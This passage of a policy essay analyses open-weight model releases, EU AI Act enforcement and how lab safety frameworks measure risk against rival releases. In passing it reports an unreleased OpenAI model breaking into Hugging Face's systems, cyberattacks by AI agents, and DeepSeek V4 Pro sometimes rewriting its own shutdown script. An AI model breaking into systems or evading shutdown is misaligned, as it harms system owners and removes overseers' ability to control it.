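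The Act dates a model from when it first became available in the EU in any form, including through an app. If xAI already offered Grok 2 to Europeans on X, publishing the weights in late August 2025 didn't make it a new model. The same would apply to Grok 3 if xAI releases its weights. This rule is lenient toward open weights, because the risks change when a hosted model becomes downloadable, and a fresh assessment would be most useful then.

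### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026. It can now demand information and documents, access a model to evaluate it, order a company to reduce risks, and fine it up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (Wilson Sonsini (2026)). The €15 million limit applies to any company with a turnover below €500 million.

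Recent amendments to the Act haven't delayed enforcement for general-purpose models. The AI Omnibus postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems until December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the system, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). Those rules cover uses such as hiring and medical devices. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, written before the Omnibus became law, noted that the proposed delay didn't directly affect the powers over general-purpose models.

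The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, with extra questions for providers of models with systemic risk (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). The Commission asked more than 30 companies how they comply with copyright rules, and asked some developers of the most advanced models about security, outside testing and monitoring after release. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technology, didn't name the recipients (Euractiv, *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*). She said the main concern was preventing people or AI from stealing models, a concern that has little relevance to weights a company gives away.

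Responding in September to incidents involving OpenAI's agents, a Commission spokesman said the Commission could in extreme cases "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). The Commission later questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about cyberattacks by their systems, according to *KI-Angriffe* (dpa-AFX, 2026). *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) was still reporting on those questions in late November.

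There is no known public action under the AI Act against Mistral, xAI or a Chinese developer. The Commission opened an investigation of X in January 2026 over sexualised images made with Grok, but under the Digital Services Act. It may also have sent some of these developers private questions in August.

The AI Office may not have enough staff. Stan (2026) reported in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that its evaluation unit had 36 staff when enforcement began. The experts who drafted the Code's safety chapter had recommended 100 for the AI safety unit. A small team will understandably start with the companies whose models recently broke into other people's computers.

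The Act will be harder to enforce against Chinese open-weight developers, even when the AI Office has more staff. Mistral is based in Paris and sells to European governments and banks, so it can't realistically ignore the Commission. A Chinese lab may have no office in the EU and earn very little there. The Commission could fine it and order European companies to stop offering its model, but the fine might be difficult to collect, and the weights would still be available from servers outside Europe.

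## How these releases affect labs that withhold weights

Neither the European Commission nor the American labs that withhold their own weights can recall a model once a Chinese lab has published it. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have to decide whether an ability is still worth guarding when anyone can download a model with a similar one. All three have safety frameworks that allow them to relax the requirements on their own models in that case. Meta's position is less settled, because in 2026 it launched its leading model without open weights and then announced that it would open a later version.

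### Publishing weights under the four frameworks

OpenAI treats a release of weights as a reason to test a model again. Its *Preparedness Framework*, last updated on 15 April 2025, lists "releasing weights" among the changes that can make an earlier assessment out of date. The framework also says testers should try to match what an attacker could get out of the model, for example by "doing finetuning if the weights will be released".

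OpenAI's framework has two main capability levels, High and Critical. A High model could significantly increase the risk from an existing route to severe harm, which OpenAI defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A Critical model could create a new route. Before deploying a High model, OpenAI must have safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk. It describes three ways to argue that safeguards work against malicious users: the model reliably refuses, monitoring catches misuse in time, or only trustworthy people have access. None of these arguments is strong once people can download the weights, so OpenAI would struggle to justify publishing those of a High model, though it doesn't state this as a rule.

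Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported on 18 August that OpenAI was rewriting this framework after an unreleased model broke into Hugging Face's systems. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* still used the old levels when it classed Astra as the company's first Critical model for cybersecurity. No new version seems to have appeared by early December.

Google is more explicit about open release. Version 3.1 of its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), dated 17 April, normally requires strong protection against theft for a model that reaches a "critical capability level". Google can accept less protection if it judges that "the benefits of the open release of model weights outweigh the risks" and that its other safeguards have made the remaining risk acceptable. Google doesn't explain how it would weigh the benefits, and a review titled *Google DeepMind’s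 Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* criticises the framework for relying on internal judgement with little outside accountability. This leaves Google considerable discretion, given that Google DeepMind (2025) wrote that access to weights "allows removal of most safeguards".

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026; version 3.4, in force since 8 July) covers theft of weights but has no rule on publishing them, presumably because Anthropic doesn't publish Claude's. The policy does limit publication indirectly. Whatever other companies do, Anthropic plans to keep filters and access controls on models that could significantly help people with basic technical training make chemical or biological weapons. It can't keep filters running on computers it doesn't control, so it couldn't publish the weights of such a model without abandoning this plan.

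Meta's 2025 framework, which METR quotes, based its thresholds on whether a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario. Fortune (2026) reports that Meta has since updated the framework and used the new version to test Muse Spark in April, so the 2025 wording may no longer apply. The Decoder's *Meta's Muse Spark is its first frontier model* describes Muse Spark as the company's first AI model without open weights. In August, Meta said it would publish the weights of Muse Spark 1.2, its most advanced model on the market. Fortune (2026) reports that Mark Zuckerberg presented open releases as critical to challenging DeepSeek and Moonshot, a competitive reason that would apply equally to a dangerous model.

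### When a rival is less careful

OpenAI has the best-known clause about rivals. If another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI "could adjust accordingly the level of safeguards that we require". It must first rigorously confirm the facts and conclude that the change wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and remain "more protective than the other AI developer". Fortune (2025) reported that critics objected to the clause when it appeared.

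The last condition makes the clause a weak justification for publishing weights. If Moonshot published a High model that anyone could run without a filter, OpenAI could loosen the filter on its own hosted model and still be more protective than Moonshot. If OpenAI published comparable weights, it would struggle to claim this unless it had first removed much of the model's dangerous knowledge.

OpenAI has a second, less noticed route. Its Safety Advisory Group, a committee of company leaders, considers "the baseline risk from other deployments" whenever it decides whether safeguards are good enough. The conditions about public acknowledgement and staying ahead of the rival don't apply to this step, so a committee that wanted to avoid announcing a change could try to reach the same result this way.

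Google's equivalent is broader than OpenAI's clause. When Google judges whether the remaining misuse risk is acceptable, it considers what other publicly available models can do. If those models are "similarly capable and have few mitigations", it expects its own release to add little risk. Google doesn't promise to announce when it relies on this argument or to stay safer than the other developer.

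Anthropic used to promise that it would keep the risks from its own models acceptable regardless of what others did. It dropped that promise on 24 February 2026, in version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, reasoning that if a careful company paused while others went ahead, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". According to *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal post by someone at the company, the policy had always allowed Anthropic to revise its commitments if other developers didn't match them. If so, the change was smaller than it looked, but readers could easily have taken the old policy as a firm promise.

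Anthropic does impose more procedure on itself than OpenAI or Google. If it considers the industry-wide risk high and justifies going ahead partly by its small share of that risk, it must explain:

- how its models and safeguards compare with competitors';
- how much the comparison affected its assessment;
- what benefits it expects from continuing;
- what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation.

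The chief executive and one other officer can normally approve the report, but if the argument plays a major part in the decision, Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must both approve it. Outsiders would at least know that Anthropic had used the argument, though this wouldn't prevent a bad decision.

An open release could also free Anthropic from its promise to delay models able to automate AI research. If all the competitors at that level can show that they have contained catastrophic risk, Anthropic will delay its own model until its safeguards match theirs. That condition would no longer hold if a single developer published such a model without a safety case. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in other situations too, but doesn't commit to doing so.

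### How a rival's release changes the answer

These clauses mostly concern safeguards on hosted models. The same reasoning has a more direct effect when a lab is deciding whether to publish weights:

1. The lab will publish a model only if doing so adds little risk.
2. It measures the added risk against the best open model already available.
3. A rival publishes a stronger open model.
4. The lab's model now adds little or nothing by that measure, so the lab can publish it.

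If *A* is the model's score on a dangerous task and *B* is the best open model's score, the rule looks only at the difference:

added ability = *A* − *B*, or zero if *B* is higher

A rival can reduce this number to zero without the lab changing anything about its own model. The fourth step is often correct, since an attacker with a better free model has little use for a worse one. But the lab has learned only that its release wouldn't add much risk, and the existing risk may already be high.

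DeepSeek's tiers work the same way. In the earlier example, the imaginary Model X scored 63 for cyberattacks and the best open model scored 58, which put Model X in L2. If a rival then published a model scoring 65, Model X would drop to L1 in that domain. DeepSeek would no longer need its ethics committee's approval on cyber grounds, even though Model X's hacking ability would not have changed.

A hosted model can also loosen the rules. Model X was in L3 for loss of control because it scored 66 and the best hosted model scored 64. If an American lab launched a hosted model that scored 70, Model X would fall to L2, and DeepSeek would no longer have to establish the safety margin that L3 requires. This would happen even if the American lab had withheld its weights because the ability was dangerous.

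Something like this happened in October 2026, although no company is known to have applied DeepSeek's rule at the time. Kimi K3.1 Pro did more than twice as well as K3 in Moonshot's test of exploiting software flaws, but DeepSeek had just published V4.1 Flash, which did slightly better. When Moonshot released K3.1 Pro, it was therefore no longer an increase over what was already available.

(The EU's code of practice contains a related provision, which lifts the duty to protect weights against theft when a more capable model is openly available.)

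### gpt-oss, August 2025

OpenAI usually withholds its weights, but it used this comparison when it released gpt-oss. In a comment to the US government, OpenAI (2024) recalled that it had released GPT-2 in stages in 2019, publishing the full weights after it saw no significant misuse. It had then offered GPT-3 only through an API, partly because it could respond to misuse more easily there. Its flagship language models stayed closed after that.

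On 5 August 2025 OpenAI published gpt-oss-120b and a smaller version, gpt-oss-20b. It had first tried to estimate how dangerous a determined attacker could make the larger model. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* describes how OpenAI's researchers retrained that model on tasks related to creating biological threats, with access to a web browser, and separately on hacking challenges.

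OpenAI found that, even after retraining, gpt-oss was weaker than the company's closed model o3 and stayed below the High level in both biology and cybersecurity. OpenAI also compared it with existing open models, including DeepSeek's R1-0528, Moonshot's Kimi K2 and Alibaba's Qwen3. The retrained gpt-oss was perhaps slightly better at biology than the best of these, but OpenAI concluded that it didn't substantially advance what open models could do.

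OpenAI defines High capability in biology by how much a model helps a novice beyond the tools available in 2021, so Chinese releases can't change that threshold. Without the Chinese models, gpt-oss would still have been below High, but it would have been a much larger advance for open models, and OpenAI would have had a weaker case for publishing it.

The decision would be harder if a future open model did reach High. OpenAI could then point out that several Chinese models had reached the same level, but its decision would depend entirely on the second comparison. That comparison would be weak because no hostile-retraining tests have been reported for Qwen3 and DeepSeek-R1. OpenAI would be relying on other companies' decisions to publish, even though those companies may never have checked how dangerous their models were.

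gpt-oss also became part of the next developer's comparison. A company that releases an open model today can cite gpt-oss, which OpenAI had justified partly by citing Chinese models.

### How much time withholding buys

A lab that withholds its weights mainly delays the day when anyone can download a model as capable as its own. The length of the delay depends on who next releases the weights of a similar model.

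For the strongest closed models, the best general estimate is about four months. Mozilla gives Epoch AI's average gap on its index of general ability as eight points, or about four months. The gap had narrowed to five points by 1 September 2026, which would be about two and a half months at the same rate. Mozilla also made its own estimate from METR's data on how long a task, measured by the time a skilled person needs, a model can complete half the time. The best closed models handled tasks 1.74 times as long as the best open ones, and the closed models' figure was doubling every 5.5 months:

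lag = 5.5 × log₂(1.74) ≈ 4.4 months

Mozilla found that the open models' figure was doubling faster, every 3.9 months. If both trends continued, open models would catch up in about 11 months:

log₂(1.74) ÷ (1/3.9 − 1/5.5) ≈ 10.7 months

I wouldn't put much weight on that projection, because open developers may find it much easier to follow the leaders than to match them. CAISI's eight-month estimate for the DeepSeek V4 Pro preview also suggests that the measured lag depends on the tests. The lag may be longer for a particular dangerous skill, as it was for Kimi K3 in exploit-building in July.

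| Model | When open models matched it | Time that withholding would have bought |
|---|---|---|
| A typical leading closed model | Usually four to eight months later | Four to eight months |
| Kimi K3, for exploiting software flaws | By 17 October 2026 (DeepSeek V4.1 Flash) | At most 12 weeks from its release on 27 July |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, for the same skill | Before its release | Almost none |
| Mistral Large 4, for cybersecurity overall | Before its release | Almost none |

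Withholding weights achieves most when a lab is well ahead of available open-weight models. OpenAI or Anthropic could keep a new ability out of downloadable models for months this way, but withholding Mistral Large 4 for a year would have made very little difference to an attacker.

The four-month figure probably understates the combined effect of the leading labs withholding weights, because it applies when they withhold nearly all their best models. If one of them published a single leading model, open models would advance by about four months, and the gap would disappear if the leading labs published every model on launch day.

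Withholding weights also lets a lab keep monitoring how people use its model, even after a rival catches up. OpenAI wrote in 2024 that it had worked with Microsoft to disrupt state-linked hackers who were using GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. OpenAI couldn't have done so if the hackers had been running the models on their own hardware. Hackers who want privacy can switch to an open model, but some won't bother, and others will want the better closed one.

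### Is restraint pointless?

The argument against withholding weights is that a lab gives up goodwill, outside research and perhaps customers, and the same ability is available for free a few months later anyway. OpenAI acknowledged in 2024 that the frontier abilities of that time "will eventually proliferate widely".

But a few months can be valuable if defenders use them. OpenAI compared such a delay to security researchers keeping a software flaw secret until the maker has fixed it. More recently, OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* described a "defender's window", a brief period in which AI may help people find and fix weaknesses before attackers have the same tools. Four months is long enough to repair and update a web browser, but not to replace old equipment in hospitals and power stations, and it is far too short to build better defences against pandemics. The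 delay also achieves much less if the lab simply waits instead of using the time, for example by giving the model to the people who maintain important software.

Small increases can also add up. If each developer allows itself to exceed the best open model by four points on a dangerous task, five releases would bring open models from 58, as in the Model X example, to 78. That is almost level with the best hosted model's 80. A fixed threshold avoids this problem because the developer compares its model with a set level of danger instead of the last release. OpenAI's 2021 baseline for biology is a fixed threshold, and METR's draft framework also uses one.

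Published weights also help rivals, who can train on the model's answers without limits, study how it works internally or build directly on it. Brand and Lambert note that NVIDIA has long relied heavily on DeepSeek's models to train its own Nemotron models. If a leading lab published its weights, the next open model might therefore arrive sooner, so withholding them may delay open models by more than the measured lag suggests. Rivals can get some of this benefit from a hosted model by collecting its answers, but the lab can limit how many it gives out.

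Another reply rests on DeepSeek's policy and doesn't depend on anyone's goodwill. If OpenAI published Astra's weights, Astra would become DeepSeek's reference for open models in cybersecurity, and any DeepSeek model less capable than Astra in that field would fall into L1 for it. By withholding the weights, OpenAI keeps DeepSeek's stricter tiers in use.

### Can restraint spread?

A lab's own restraint matters little if several others are about to release their weights. Suppose three rivals have equally dangerous models and each has a 50% chance of releasing its weights within the next few months. The chance that none does is 0.5³, or 12.5%. If a shared norm reduced each rival's chance to 20%, the chance that none did would be 0.8³, or about 51%. Real decisions aren't independent, since one release makes the next easier to justify. But this makes a norm more important, because persuading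 the first lab to wait may keep the others waiting too.

DeepSeek's policy is some evidence that such norms can spread. The company used to publish all its weights, but it now has conditions for withholding them, with risk categories much like those in the EU's code. DeepSeek very likely drew on earlier frameworks, including those of Western labs.

It is less clear that Western labs' decisions to withhold weights influenced DeepSeek. By December 2026 the company had several other reasons for its policy. China had proposed export controls on AI models, the EU had begun enforcing its AI Act, and Concordia AI had just reported that V4 Pro sometimes rewrote its own shutdown script. DeepSeek may also want the option of selling its best model only as a hosted service, and a safety policy would give it a respectable reason to do so. The policy disappeared from its website within a day, and DeepSeek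 isn't known to have withheld any model under it. The policy suggests that the language and methods of safety frameworks have spread, but it is weaker evidence that labs have become more restrained.

Norms can also weaken as they spread. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* raised the concern that other companies would use Anthropic's rewrite as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. GovAI still thought it better for Anthropic to be honest about its limits than to keep promises it wouldn't follow. That seems right, but it leaves DeepSeek with a mixed example, because the labs that showed it how to write a framework have been making their own promises more dependent on competitors.

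### The American debate over open weights

The US government could affect this competition in ways no single lab can, and in the summer of 2026 officials considered restricting open-weight models. In NVIDIA's letter of 24 July, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), 25 companies and organisations, including Meta, Microsoft, Mistral, IBM and Mozilla, opposed restrictions. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google did not sign. The letter concedes that published weights are "beyond the original developer's control", but argues that defenders need models as capable as the attackers'.

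That is a good argument for giving defenders access, but a weaker one for giving it to everyone at once. The signatories also want protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms". Nobody can recall released weights, so a rule that waits for demonstrated harm would come too late for the model that caused it, though such a rule would be sensible for most products.

In August Zuckerberg also argued against restricting foreign open models and asked Washington to support American ones. By September, according to Mozilla, Washington had "debated a ban and declined it". Many of the companies involved had money at stake. For example, NVIDIA sells the chips that open models run on, and Meta was about to release an open model.

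A ban on Chinese weights would have done little to change the baseline that labs compare their models against. Attackers outside the United States could still have downloaded the weights, and so could Americans willing to break the law. The ban might have stopped American hosting companies from offering the largest models, which would have inconvenienced people without their own hardware. Much of the burden would have fallen on lawful businesses and researchers.

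Brand and Lambert report that the government took a narrower step in October, when the Department of Homeland Security issued an order restricting DeepSeek and its models from federal civilian procurement. It isn't clear whether the order covers models that others have fine-tuned from DeepSeek's or trained on their outputs, a question that could affect NVIDIA's Nemotron. The order may reduce the government's dependence on a Chinese supplier, but attackers can still download the same models, so it gives a lab no reason to change its view of marginal risk.

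Controls on computing power could make a bigger difference, because they affect how soon the next strong open model arrives. A rule that took effect on 19 November requires licences for advanced AI chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. Chinese labs had been using such data centres abroad to get around chip import limits. The Business Times reported in November, citing unnamed sources, that Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses this access entirely.

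That would lengthen the delay a lab gains by withholding its weights. If Moonshot now releases a major model about every six months, a lab that launches at a random point in the cycle has three months on average before the next one. With a year between releases, it would have six. The real effect would probably be smaller, since Moonshot may keep some of its access and other developers could publish first. The extra months would come from slowing Moonshot's training, and Moonshot would still have no public rule for deciding whether to release a finished model.
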